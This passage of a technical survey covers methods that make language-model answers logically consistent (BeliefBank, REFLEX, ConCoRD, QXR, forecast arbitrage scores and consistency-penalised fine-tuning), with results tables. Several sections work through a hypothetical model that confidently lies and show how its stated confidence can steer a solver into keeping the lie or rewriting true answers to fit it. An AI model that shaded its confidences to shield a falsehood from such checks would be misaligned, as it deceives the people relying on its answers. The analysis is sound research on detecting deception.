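An exact solver called RC2 then finds an assignment with the lowest total penalty, using the same kind of objective as BeliefBank. In the ice example, the model had rated the claim that heating ice leaves a puddle as false, although it rated both premises as true and also rated as true that they implied the claim. Changing the claim's rating to true carried the smallest penalty and gave the correct answer. REFLEX finally discards any rules that conflict with the revised beliefs, so the remaining graph is consistent and shows how the system reached its answer.

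The model's raw confidences could not serve directly as costs, because most of them were close to 0 or 1. REFLEX converts a raw confidence *c* to

$$e^{9(c-1)} \text{ for a statement and } 1.02\,e^{36(c-1)} \text{ for an implication.}$$

A raw confidence of 0.99 becomes about 0.91 for a statement and 0.71 for an implication. A raw confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.41 for a statement and 0.03 for an implication, so an implication at that level has almost no influence. Kassner and colleagues tuned this conversion on practice questions from EntailmentBank, one of their three datasets.

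They tested REFLEX on 339 questions from EntailmentBank, 500 from OBQA and 784 from QuaRTz, all of which call for some reasoning.

| Dataset | Violation rate, Entailer alone | Violation rate, with REFLEX | Accuracy, Entailer alone | Accuracy, with REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 13.0% | 3.9% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 11.8% | 4.1% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 14.3% | 3.4% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

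REFLEX removed between 65% and 76% of the violations, but accuracy hardly changed. The rules linking statements to their negations contributed most. When Kassner and colleagues left them out on the practice questions, the violation rate rose from 3.9% to 9.6%, compared with 6.2% without the implications and 4.2% without the multiple-choice rule.

### Where the rules come from

The source of the rules probably explains part of the difference in accuracy. BeliefBank's rules bring in knowledge from outside the model, so a fact from ConceptNet can correct one of Macaw's errors. REFLEX relies only on the model's own beliefs, and a model with a false belief may also generate the rules that support it. The scoring differed too, since the BeliefBank test scored thousands of separate facts, while the REFLEX test scored only the final choice, which many repairs inside a graph leave unchanged.

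REFLEX can handle any subject on which the model can generate explanations, whereas BeliefBank covers only its 121 concepts. REFLEX's rules can also have several premises, so they can represent conflicts that comparing statements two at a time would miss. For example, any two of the claims "Ann is older than Bea", "Bea is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Ann" can be true together, but all three cannot. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that larger sets can also be contradictory even when every pair is consistent. This also limits systems such as ConCoRD that use an NLI model to judge pairs.

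QXR, a method by He and colleagues, uses no written rules. Instead, it uses a language model to judge whether all the claims in a set can be true together. If the answer is no, QXR repeatedly divides the set until it finds a contradictory group in which removing any one claim would make the rest consistent. It then removes a small number of claims, at least one from each such group, and checks again. The claims come from documents rather than the model's own beliefs, but the same procedure could also be applied to those beliefs.

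A more direct alternative to QXR is to show the model all the claims at once and ask it for the largest consistent subset. On sets of about 30 claims from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57.4% of the claims it should have kept with this direct approach and 96.8% with QXR. On a second dataset, FEVER, where the conflicts are often simpler, the direct approach did slightly better, at 98.4% against 95.8%. A separate search procedure seems to help most when the contradictions are subtle.

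### Wrong repairs and growing graphs

Many weak rules can together outweigh a correct answer. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but it also said that rats catch mice and have tails. Several rules weakly linked these traits to being a cat, and their combined weight made the solver change the answer to yes, despite a strong rule that a rat is not a feline.

Kassner and colleagues also examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of them, the graph lacked an important rule. For instance, REFLEX concluded that a person cannot survive the loss of a lung because the graph did not include the fact that people have two lungs and can live with one.

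In another 30% or so, the solver failed to correct a false belief, either because the model was too confident in it or because the graph held too little evidence against it. For example, the model was highly confident that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that reservoirs always provide fresh water. To make the beliefs consistent, the solver overruled the model's correct denial that river deltas always provide fresh water, which made the answer worse.

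Wrong rules accounted for about 10% of the errors. For example, the model accepted that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. Most of the other errors involved ambiguous statements or questions with more than one reasonable answer.

Larger graphs also take more computation to solve. Three statements can be labeled true or false in eight ways, and 30 statements in more than a billion. *Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry* (2026) shows that choosing the best consistent set of answers is NP-hard even in very restricted cases, so no known method solves every instance quickly. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) reports a similar difficulty for answers that relate one item to another. If each answer is drawn as an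 arrow between two items, a contradiction appears as a loop. Finding the smallest share of arrows that must be removed to eliminate the loops is too hard to compute exactly in general, so the paper gives an upper bound on the inconsistency.

REFLEX spent most of its running time building the graph. A typical graph had about 600 nodes, and each call to the model took about two seconds, so building it would take about 20 minutes if the calls ran one after another, or about ten seconds if as many as possible ran at once. The solver, RC2, needed less than a millisecond per question.

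### Successors on newer models

Newer models still need this kind of repair. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 493 sets of related questions and found that they often contradicted themselves.

*LogicVault* (2026) has a similar design to BeliefBank. It translates each answer into formal logic and uses Z3, the solver BeliefBank used, to check the answer against a permanent store of earlier beliefs. When it finds a conflict, it shows the model a minimal set of statements that cannot all be true and asks for a revision, rather than simply reversing an answer. This reduced contradictions between answers by 78% across six models and improved accuracy on single questions in three reasoning benchmarks.

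Salla and colleagues give more detailed results for a similar method. They wrote 390 case files, each a set of premises about something like a schedule or an access policy. They then asked the model groups of about five related questions, each about whether a statement followed from the premises, contradicted them or was left open. After each answer, a solver checked whether the premises and all the answers so far could be true together. If not, the model received the conflicting answers and had up to two attempts to fix them, preferably by changing as few earlier answers as possible.

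For DeepSeek-R1, the share of question groups answered without contradiction rose from 56% to 94%, and accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Four other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B, improved by similar amounts. A majority vote over 20 samples per question gave DeepSeek-R1 slightly higher accuracy, 86%, but left only 63% of the groups consistent. The vote took 2.75 times as long as plain answering, compared with 1.55 times for the solver method.

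Accuracy may have risen here, unlike in REFLEX, because the premises are stipulated to be true, so the solver can check answers against something known to be right, as BeliefBank could with its hand-collected rules. The measure also counts a whole group as inconsistent if a single answer conflicts with the premises, even when the answers don't contradict each other.

The translation into logic is a new source of error. About 7% of translations were wrong in a sample of 100 cases, mostly because the model added irrelevant variables or left out a step. When a translation fails, or two repair attempts do not resolve a conflict, the system changes the answer to "unknown". Salla and colleagues found that the share of "unknown" answers stayed almost the same, so most of the improvement must have come from changes to other answers, not from avoiding contradictions by answering "unknown" more often.

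## Correcting answers with estimated relations: ConCoRD

ConCoRD, short for Consistency Correction through Relation Detection, uses a second model to estimate how the answers relate to each other. BeliefBank instead uses hand-collected rules, and REFLEX gets its rules from the answering model. Mitchell and colleagues designed ConCoRD to work with ready-made models, so it needs labelled questions only to tune its settings.

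### From questions to related statements

ConCoRD handles questions in batches. For each question, the answering model proposes one or more candidate answers, each with a probability. Suppose the questions ask for the capitals of Afghanistan and Georgia, and the model ranks Tbilisi first for both, with Kabul second for Afghanistan. ConCoRD can detect the mistake only by comparing the two answers, because a city is unlikely to be the capital of two countries. It can then switch the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul.

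To find such conflicts, ConCoRD uses an NLI model, which predicts whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is unrelated to another. NLI models take statements as input, so a small language model first combines each question and candidate answer into one, such as "Tbilisi is the capital of Afghanistan". For yes-or-no questions, ConCoRD uses the affirmative statement. If a model answers no to "Does a sparrow have feet?" with a probability of 0.60, the statement "a sparrow has feet" gets a probability of 0.40.

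The NLI model then compares each pair of sentences in both orders and outputs the most likely label with its probability. If each sentence entails the other, ConCoRD treats them as equivalent. It discards any relation whose probability falls below a threshold, λ. The number of comparisons grows quickly with batch size. BeliefBank has about 149 facts for each animal or plant, so each one requires about 22,000 comparisons.

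### Scoring a set of answers

ConCoRD combines the two models' probabilities in a factor graph, which expresses the score of a whole set of answers as a product of small terms called factors. Each statement *i* has a value *z*ᵢ, which is 1 if ConCoRD accepts the statement and 0 if it rejects it. If the answering model gave the statement a probability of *p*ᵢ, its factor is

$$\phi_i(z_i)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{p_i}{1-p_i} & \text{if } z_i=1\\[2mm] 1 & \text{if } z_i=0.\end{cases}$$

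The fraction is the odds that the statement is true. Accepting a statement raises the score if its probability is above 0.5 and lowers it if the probability is below 0.5.

Each relation also has a factor. If the NLI model gave the relation a probability of *q*, the factor is 1 when the chosen values satisfy the relation and 1 − *q* when they break it. Breaking a relation that has a probability of 0.90 divides the score by ten. When a question has several candidate answers, another factor sets the score to zero unless ConCoRD accepts exactly one.

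A number β between 0 and 1 determines how much each model counts. The full score, for sets that meet the one-answer condition, is

$$\phi(z)=\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{\beta z_i}\;\prod_{\text{broken relations } r}(1-q_r)^{1-\beta}.$$

When β is 1, ConCoRD returns the model's original answers, and when β is 0, it disregards the model's confidence and searches only for answers that satisfy the relations. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a weighted MaxSAT solver can search for the best set of answers. In the yes-or-no experiments, the search took less than 4 milliseconds per question on average.

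### A repair, and the same repair faced with a lie

Suppose a model gives "a sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.95 and "a sparrow has feet" a probability of 0.40, and the NLI model gives a probability of 0.90 that the first entails the second. The model answers yes to the first and no to the second, which violates the entailment. The odds are 19 for "bird" and 0.67 for "feet". With β at 0.5, every factor has the same exponent, so the scores below omit it without changing which set of answers scores highest.

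The first column of scores is for this honest mistake. In the other two columns, the model has learned that sparrows have feet but confidently denies it, assigning "a sparrow has feet" a probability of only 0.02.

| Bird | Feet | Honest mistake, entailment 0.90 | Confident lie, entailment 0.90 | Confident lie, entailment 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | **12.7** | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| yes | no | 1.9 | **1.9** | 0.57 |
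| no | yes | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| no | no | 1 | 1 | **1** |

The solver corrects the honest mistake by changing "feet" to yes. When the model lies, the outcome depends on the NLI model's confidence in the entailment. At 0.90, the entailment is too weak to outweigh either answer, so the contradiction remains. At 0.97, keeping the contradiction scores only 0.57, and the highest-scoring set of answers denies both statements. The solver has then replaced a true answer with a false one that is consistent with the lie.

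Once the entailment is strong enough to force a change, the solver keeps whichever answer the model stated more confidently. Here the odds were 19 to 1 for "bird" and 49 to 1 against "feet", so the solver kept the denial. If the lying model had given its denial a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.98, accepting both statements would have scored 1.2 and the solver would have corrected the lie. A lying model can therefore influence the repair through the confidence it reports.

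Further truthful answers can also overrule the lie. Suppose the questioner asks whether a sparrow has toes, the model answers yes with probability 0.95, and the NLI model gives probability 0.97 that having toes entails having feet. Accepting all three statements now scores 7.4, while denying all three still scores 1. To keep its lie in the corrected answers, the model would also have to lie about the toes.

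Even when the solver rejects the lie, the corrected answers no longer contain the contradiction that might have exposed it, so an investigator also needs the raw answers.

### The entailment correction

The basic scoring is biased against beliefs with many consequences. Suppose a model affirms that a sparrow is a bird, again with a probability of 0.95, and affirms eight consequences but firmly denies two others. If each entailment has a probability of 0.90, keeping "bird" scores 19 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.19, relative to a score of 1 for dropping it, so two denials that might be mistakes are enough to remove the belief. The eight affirmed consequences make no difference, because an entailment with a false premise also counts as satisfied.

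Mitchell and colleagues therefore added an entailment correction, which lowers an entailment's factor to √(1 − *q*) when ConCoRD rejects the premise. The factor is still 1 when ConCoRD accepts both statements and 1 − *q* when it accepts only the premise. Rejecting "bird" now multiplies the score by 0.32 for each of the ten consequences, or by about 0.00001 altogether, so the solver keeps "bird".

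The correction also changes the result for the lie about feet. At an entailment probability of 0.97, denying both statements now scores 0.17 instead of 1, so the solver keeps the contradiction, which scores 0.57. At probabilities above about 0.98, the solver accepts both statements and overturns the lie.

The result also depends on β, so developers who choose β to suit honest mistakes also decide, without intending to, how the system treats lies. For Macaw-Large, a 770-million-parameter version of the question-answering model from the earlier examples, Mitchell and colleagues found that a β of 0.753 worked best, together with the correction. This value still fixes the honest mistake, but it would leave the contradiction in the lying example unless the entailment had a probability above 0.99999. For LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images, the best β was 0.208, which gives the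 NLI model much more influence. The solver would then overturn the lie even at an entailment probability of 0.90.

### Results on BeliefBank

Mitchell and colleagues tuned β and λ on 1,072 BeliefBank facts and tested ConCoRD on 12,636 others. They also ran the solver with BeliefBank's hand-collected rules instead of the NLI model's estimates. Consistency in the table is one minus the violation rate, which they measured against the hand-collected rules.

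| Model | Set-up | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | Alone | 0.831 | 0.835 |
| Macaw-Large | ConCoRD | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| Macaw-Large | Hand-collected rules | 0.862 | 0.934 |
| Macaw-3B | Alone | 0.855 | 0.871 |
| Macaw-3B | ConCoRD | 0.931 | 0.947 |
| Macaw-3B | Hand-collected rules | 0.905 | 0.936 |

ConCoRD removed about half of Macaw-Large's violations and raised its accuracy by 8.3 points. Macaw-3B, a larger and better model, improved nearly as much.

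With the hand-collected rules, Macaw-Large was slightly more consistent than with ConCoRD, but its accuracy was 5.2 points lower. The lower accuracy is surprising because Kassner and colleagues used those rules to derive many of the correct answers, which should have given the rules an advantage in this test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting relations and filtering out the doubtful ones may work better than rigidly following a fixed list. An NLI model can also detect relations missing from the list.

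ConCoRD changed 1,000 of Macaw-3B's answers, about 8% of the total. Of these, 723 became correct and 277 became wrong. None of the original answers were attempts to deceive, so an investigator who treated every changed answer as a suspected lie would mostly find honest errors.

The more useful type of relation differed between the two models. Macaw-Large reached an F1 of 0.892 with contradictions alone but only 0.827 with entailments alone, slightly below its score without any repair. Macaw-3B did better with entailments alone (0.917) than with contradictions alone (0.865). The entailment correction raised F1 far more for Macaw-3B, from 0.886 to 0.931, than for Macaw-Large, from 0.909 to 0.914.

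### Images and added facts

ConCoRD can also choose among answers in open-ended tasks. ConVQA is a set of related questions about pictures, such as "What color is the horse?" and "Is the horse brown?" For each of 6,751 questions, Mitchell and colleagues took the two most likely answers from LXMERT and the two most likely from ViLT, another model for images. ConCoRD raised LXMERT's accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6% and ViLT's from 78.4% to 80.4%. The share of question groups with every answer correct rose from 36.0% to 40.9% for LXMERT and from 48.9% to 54.8% for ViLT.

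Always choosing the better of the two candidates would have given LXMERT an accuracy of 82.4%, so ConCoRD achieved about 30% of the possible gain. For ViLT, it achieved about 20%. Some failures came from the rewriting step, which produced a faulty sentence that the NLI model could not use. In another case, the answering model was so confident in a wrong answer that the solver changed a correct answer to match it, as in the sparrow example.

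In a third experiment, Mitchell and colleagues added a trusted fact to the graph. They used Natural Questions, a dataset of questions with answers in Wikipedia, and took four candidate answers to each question from versions of T5, an older language model. They retrieved a relevant sentence from the source article, fixed it as true, and used the NLI model to compare it with each candidate. In one example, the answering model's top answer for Australia's first capital was Canberra. After ConCoRD added a sentence identifying Melbourne as the initial capital, it selected Melbourne.

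The average improvement was small. For the largest T5 model, the word overlap between the chosen and correct answers rose from 0.332 to 0.351; always choosing the best candidate would have given 0.423. The tuned β was 0.072, so the choice depended almost entirely on the NLI model.

An investigator could also use a trusted fact to keep the solver from dropping a true belief because of a lie. In the earlier example, this would mean fixing "a sparrow is a bird" as true. But at an entailment probability of 0.97, the solver would still accept the lie about feet, because the confidence assigned to it outweighs the entailment.

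### Later tests and newer models

All the answering models in these experiments date from 2021 or earlier. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) compared its own fine-tuning method with ConCoRD, also using Macaw-Large. ConCoRD scored 0.91 on both accuracy and consistency, and the fine-tuned model scored higher on both. The test took about 3,670 seconds with ConCoRD and about 2,410 with the fine-tuned model, which needs no NLI model or solver after training.

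Calanzone and colleagues also measured the consistency of Llama-3.1-8B, a newer open-weight model, without any repair. When it affirmed the premise of a BeliefBank rule, it affirmed the conclusion only 54% of the time. So even a newer model can have many inconsistencies for a method like ConCoRD to correct, although they did not try ConCoRD on it. They also point out that a solver compares only the answers within one batch, so it may settle the same question differently in two batches.

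The NLI model is probably the easiest part of ConCoRD to update. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar factor graph to check the claims in a long text against retrieved documents. It gives each document a probability of 0.99 and each claim an initial probability of 0.5, then uses the relations to calculate how likely each claim is. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, replacing an older NLI model with Llama-3.1-70B raised F1 from 0.53 to 0.83. The older model found far too many contradictions, and the system using it marked 16 of the roughly 31 claims in a typical biography as contradicted, compared with two with Llama.

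In a simpler version, Marinescu and colleagues compared each claim only with the documents retrieved for that claim. The older NLI model then scored 0.66 and Llama 0.70. Comparing every claim with every document therefore helped when the relations came from Llama and hurt when they came from the older model. ConCoRD compares every pair of statements in a batch, so it too could suffer from spurious relations. Its threshold λ removes low-confidence relations, but not wrong ones that the NLI model predicts with high confidence.

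A better NLI model would still check statements only in pairs, whereas QXR, a method from He and colleagues, checks them in sets. On conflicting passages like those a search system might retrieve, QXR raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's F1 score over direct questioning from 0.861 to 0.904, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.882 to 0.870.

In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of solver repair for models from 2026. They gave five models 360 short narratives and asked how every pair of events related in time, with 13 possible answers such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". The models answered for each pair in both orders, so the two answers could be checked against each other. For example, if A comes before B, B must come after A. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave contradictory answers on 0.3% of pairs, GPT-6-Luna on 6.4%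 and Qwen3.7-Flash on 37.6%.

A solver then looked for a consistent timeline that changed as few answers as possible. On the questions the four main models answered, this changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Only 22% to 55% of the solver's changes turned a wrong answer into a right one, compared with 72% of ConCoRD's changes to Macaw-3B. The comparison is rough, because with 13 options a solver can replace one wrong answer with another. This solver also had no probabilities, so it gave guesses and confident answers equal weight, which ConCoRD is designed to avoid.

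DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave almost no contradictory answers across the two orders, but about a quarter of its answers were wrong, and a solver can do little to correct errors that cause no contradiction.

Sakhawat and colleagues also found that errors tended to occur together. When a model answered correctly about two events, its correct answers about other pairs implied that answer 66% to 78% of the time. When it was wrong, they implied the correct answer only 1% to 4% of the time. A solver would therefore usually lack the related correct answers it needs to fix an error.

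*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* gives an older example of the same difficulty. The researchers asked models to compare the positions of US states, reversed the comparisons that formed loops, and drew a map from the result. About 1% to 2% of GPT-4o's comparisons were inconsistent, and its repaired map resembled the real one. Qwen2-7B had inconsistency scores of 74% for east-west comparisons and 21% for north-south ones. Its repaired map was fully consistent, but the states were scattered almost at random.

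## Making probability estimates obey the laws of probability

BeliefBank, REFLEX and ConCoRD all end by accepting or rejecting each statement. Methods for repairing forecasts adjust the probabilities instead, because a forecast that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning neither affirms nor denies a win.

### How a bettor profits from contradictory estimates

The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, and an event can't be less likely than another event that implies it. In an example from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a forecaster breaks the second law by giving a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%.

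Suppose the forecaster will buy or sell, at its stated probability, a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens. A bettor buys the ticket on the candidate winning by at least 1% for $0.40 and sells the ticket on winning by at least 5% for $0.50, gaining $0.10. If the candidate wins by 5% or more, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If the margin is between 1% and 5%, only the bettor's ticket pays, and the profit rises to $1.10. Otherwise neither pays, so the bettor makes at least $0.10 whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) shows that the same pair of bets exploits any violation of this law.

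Negation works similarly. If the forecaster gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6, the bettor sells both tickets for $1.10 and pays out exactly $1. If the two probabilities add up to less than 1, the bettor buys both.

### Turning the profit into a score

Raw profit is a poor measure of incoherence because doubling every stake doubles it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* therefore treats the existence of a Dutch book as a yes-or-no test. Andrews and Sarkar avoid the problem by using profit per unit staked, which is 0.05 for both examples above. In the election example, moving each forecast by that amount, to 0.45, makes them consistent.

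*Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes this score as a training penalty because it changes smoothly with the estimates and can be calculated without knowing what happened. Andrews and Sarkar could therefore score GPT-OSS-120B on stock returns two, five and ten years ahead. Its average score was between 0.007 and 0.008, compared with 0.002 for next-day returns. However, the score depends on which questions are asked, and adding events to a set can raise it but never lower it.

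*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) limits the profit differently, using a hypothetical bookmaker whose prices move as the bettor trades. Moving a price from *p* to *p*′ earns the bettor log(*p*′/*p*) if the event happens and log((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives 0.7 and 0.4 to two wordings of the same question, and the bettor moves both prices to 0.555. If the event happens, the bettor loses 0.232 on the first and gains 0.327 on the second. If it doesn't, the bettor gains 0.394 on the first and loses 0.299 on the second. The profit is about 0.095 either way, which is the most the bettor can guarantee.

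For a claim with probability *p* and its negation with probability *q*, the sure profit is

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1 instead of 1 and get an inconsistency score of 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for a failed check. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057 because a few percentage points matter more when a probability is close to 0 or 1.

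### Adjusting forecasts after the model answers

Paleka and colleagues used ten checks, including rules for "and", "or" and conditional probability. One conditional check requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both A and B. They compared the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

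Across a range of 2024 models, sure profit on this conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Some checks are therefore much better indicators of accuracy than others, and part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

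ArbitrageForecaster is a repair method used to test whether making forecasts more consistent also makes them more accurate. For each question, it generates one or more related questions, asks the model for the probability of each, and calculates where a bettor would move the prices. It then returns the new price for the original question. In the example with two wordings, it would return 0.555.

One round of adjustment doesn't guarantee consistency. If a model gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 to three successive rewordings, the method adjusts the first against the second and the second against the third. The first two estimates become about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ. Further rounds narrow the gap, but using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question in one round and about 5.8 million in four. Paleka and colleagues put the cost of four rounds at about $2,500 per question, even with the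 inexpensive GPT-4o-mini, so they tried only a few checks.

The table shows average sure profits on the news questions after four rounds. The "evidence" check requires the probability of A to equal the average of its probabilities if B is true and if B is false, weighted by how likely each case is.

| Check used for adjustment | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
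|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each adjustment improved results on the check it targeted. Adjusting for negation reduced negation failures from 43% to 9% of cases, but raised failures of the "and" check from 20% to 65% and made the forecasts less accurate. Only adjusting for the evidence check lowered the average profit on all ten checks, and it slightly improved accuracy. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method did not reliably improve accuracy or results on the checks it did not target.

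The sure profit is also a guaranteed improvement in accuracy, measured by the total logarithmic score of all the forecasts in the set. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an earlier theorem that gives a similar guarantee, under the Brier score, for moving forecasts to the nearest consistent values. In the election example, that means moving both to 0.45. If the candidate loses, the total squared error falls from 0.410 to 0.405, but the error on the "at least 1%" forecast rises from 0.160 to about 0.203. ArbitrageForecaster returns only one forecast from each set, and it may be the one that got worse. The guarantee also fails if the generated question doesn't have the intended logical relation to the original.

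### Training a model to reconcile forecasts

The reasoning behind the forecasts of 0.40 and 0.50 might show which one is wrong, which is impossible to tell from the numbers alone. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a model to read the reasoning for a whole cluster of related forecasts before revising any of them.

For each original question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote its negation, a chain of events in which each implies the next and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. The resulting clusters averaged about seven questions. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, answered each question separately with a probability and a short explanation. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the questions, probabilities and explanations in a cluster and revised each probability.

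They fine-tuned Qwen to minimise

$$L = 0.33\,L_{\text{Brier}} + 0.34\,L_{\text{close}} + 0.33\,L_{\text{consistent}}.$$

The first term is the Brier score on the original questions, whose outcomes were known. The second is the average squared difference between the revised and original forecasts. The third penalises negation pairs and sets of alternatives whose probabilities do not add to 1, and events forecast as more likely than something they imply. The second and third terms cover every question in the cluster, including the generated ones.

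The questions came from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test that draws on prediction markets and on datasets such as economic statistics. Yuan and colleagues trained on questions released between March 2025 and mid-February 2026 and tested on 1,587 questions released between May 10 and July 5, 2026. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138. The table compares this result with alternatives, showing each as a change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

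| Method | Brier score | Violations of sum-to-one rules | Violations of implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No consistency term | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| No explanations | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Ten answers to the same question instead of a cluster | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| GPT-5.1 instead of the fine-tuned Qwen | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
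| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 instructed to satisfy the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last two methods removed every violation, but one improved accuracy only slightly and the other reduced it. Removing the consistency term from training did not significantly change accuracy but left far more contradictions. Removing the explanations eliminated most of the accuracy gain but preserved nearly all of the consistency gain.

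Yuan and colleagues argue that using the reasoning behind related forecasts to reconcile them makes them more accurate. The reasoning clearly matters, but the related questions seem to matter much less, because the version that read ten answers to the same question was almost as accurate as the full method. Averaging ten forecasts, which required no training, was not significantly less accurate either. Most of the improvement probably came from reading more evidence and learning from past outcomes how to weigh it.

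### What real outcomes contribute

A consistency term cannot distinguish a good forecast from a bad one if both obey the rules. Suppose an event does not happen, and three forecasters had given these probabilities:

| Forecast | Event | Negation | Sure profit | Squared error on the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Hedged | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Confident and false | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.96 |

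All three are perfectly consistent, even though the third is a false story, so we can only tell them apart by the outcome. Keeping revised forecasts close to the originals would not help either, because if the original forecast was a lie, the closeness term would reward the model for preserving it.

Yuan and colleagues did not train a version without outcomes, but Dragonevskiy observed both kinds of failure in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The training rewarded correct answers to factual questions. It also penalised the sure profit a bettor could make when the model gave inconsistent probabilities to a statement and its negation, or to the same question in a Russian and an English format. On new statements, the typical profit from negations fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but in two of the four runs the model did no better than chance on questions that required it to link simple comparisons. Some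 of the failed models gave every statement a probability of 0.5, and others gave confident, consistent answers that had little to do with the truth.

The correct answers in this first experiment did not directly constrain the statements used in the bets. Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on those statements whenever their truth was known. Eight of ten runs met the stability criterion, and average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% for models trained on facts alone. The second experiment also put less weight on the sure profit and kept the best version from each run, so the Brier penalty may not explain all the improvement. But in four more runs with the original weight on profit, average accuracy on the linked comparisons was 95.1%, up from 70.4% without the penalty.

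The consistency term was still necessary when models were trained on known answers. With the Brier penalty but no penalty on profit, a bettor could make an average of 0.137 by exploiting differences between the two question formats, about as much as with models trained on facts alone. With both penalties, the average profit was 0.041.

Training on outcomes alone can still improve forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a model with rewards based on real outcomes. On 965 new questions, every version had a better Brier score than the original model. The trained versions were also better calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened.

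A single outcome is a noisy training signal, however, because unlikely events sometimes happen. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) shows a related limit of training on true answers, although it does not test coherence across related questions. It compares two versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights after seeing a user's earlier choices. One was trained on the flights users preferred, and the other on the recommendations of a program that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The first agreed with the program's best recommendation 69% of the time, and the second 84%. Training on the program's best guesses from the available evidence therefore worked better than training on the true answers, but no such program exists for most real forecasts.

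Consistency may also extend the benefit of known outcomes to related questions. Yuan and colleagues trained without the outcomes of the negated questions, yet the Brier score on those questions improved by 20%. If a developer knows that an event did not happen, the Brier term penalises a lie about the event, and the consistency term discourages the model from repeating the lie in other words. But when nobody knows the outcome of any question in a cluster, a model can satisfy the consistency term by changing its honest answers to fit a lie.

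## Fine-tuning with a penalty for contradictions

Yuan and colleagues trained their forecasting model on an objective with one term for accuracy and another for consistency. Pres and colleagues argue that the same combination can address many kinds of contradiction, from paraphrases that get different answers to claims that cannot all be true. Unlike a solver, this training changes the model itself, so it also affects answers that nobody checks.

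### Three ways to impose consistency

Pres and colleagues propose a score, φ, that is −1 when a group of related answers is contradictory and 0 when it is consistent. Its average over sampled answers, E[φ], is therefore the negative of the violation rate. A simple program can check yes-or-no answers for contradictions, while longer answers usually need another language model as a judge.

Let *L*(θ) be the ordinary training objective for a model with weights θ. Developers can then add consistency in three ways:

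$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hard constraint:}\quad & \max_\theta\; L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to } \mathbb{E}[\varphi]=0\\
\text{Weighted penalty:}\quad & \max_\theta\; L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi]\\
\text{Projection:}\quad & \max_\theta\; L(\theta)-\min_{q\in Q}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)
\end{aligned}$$

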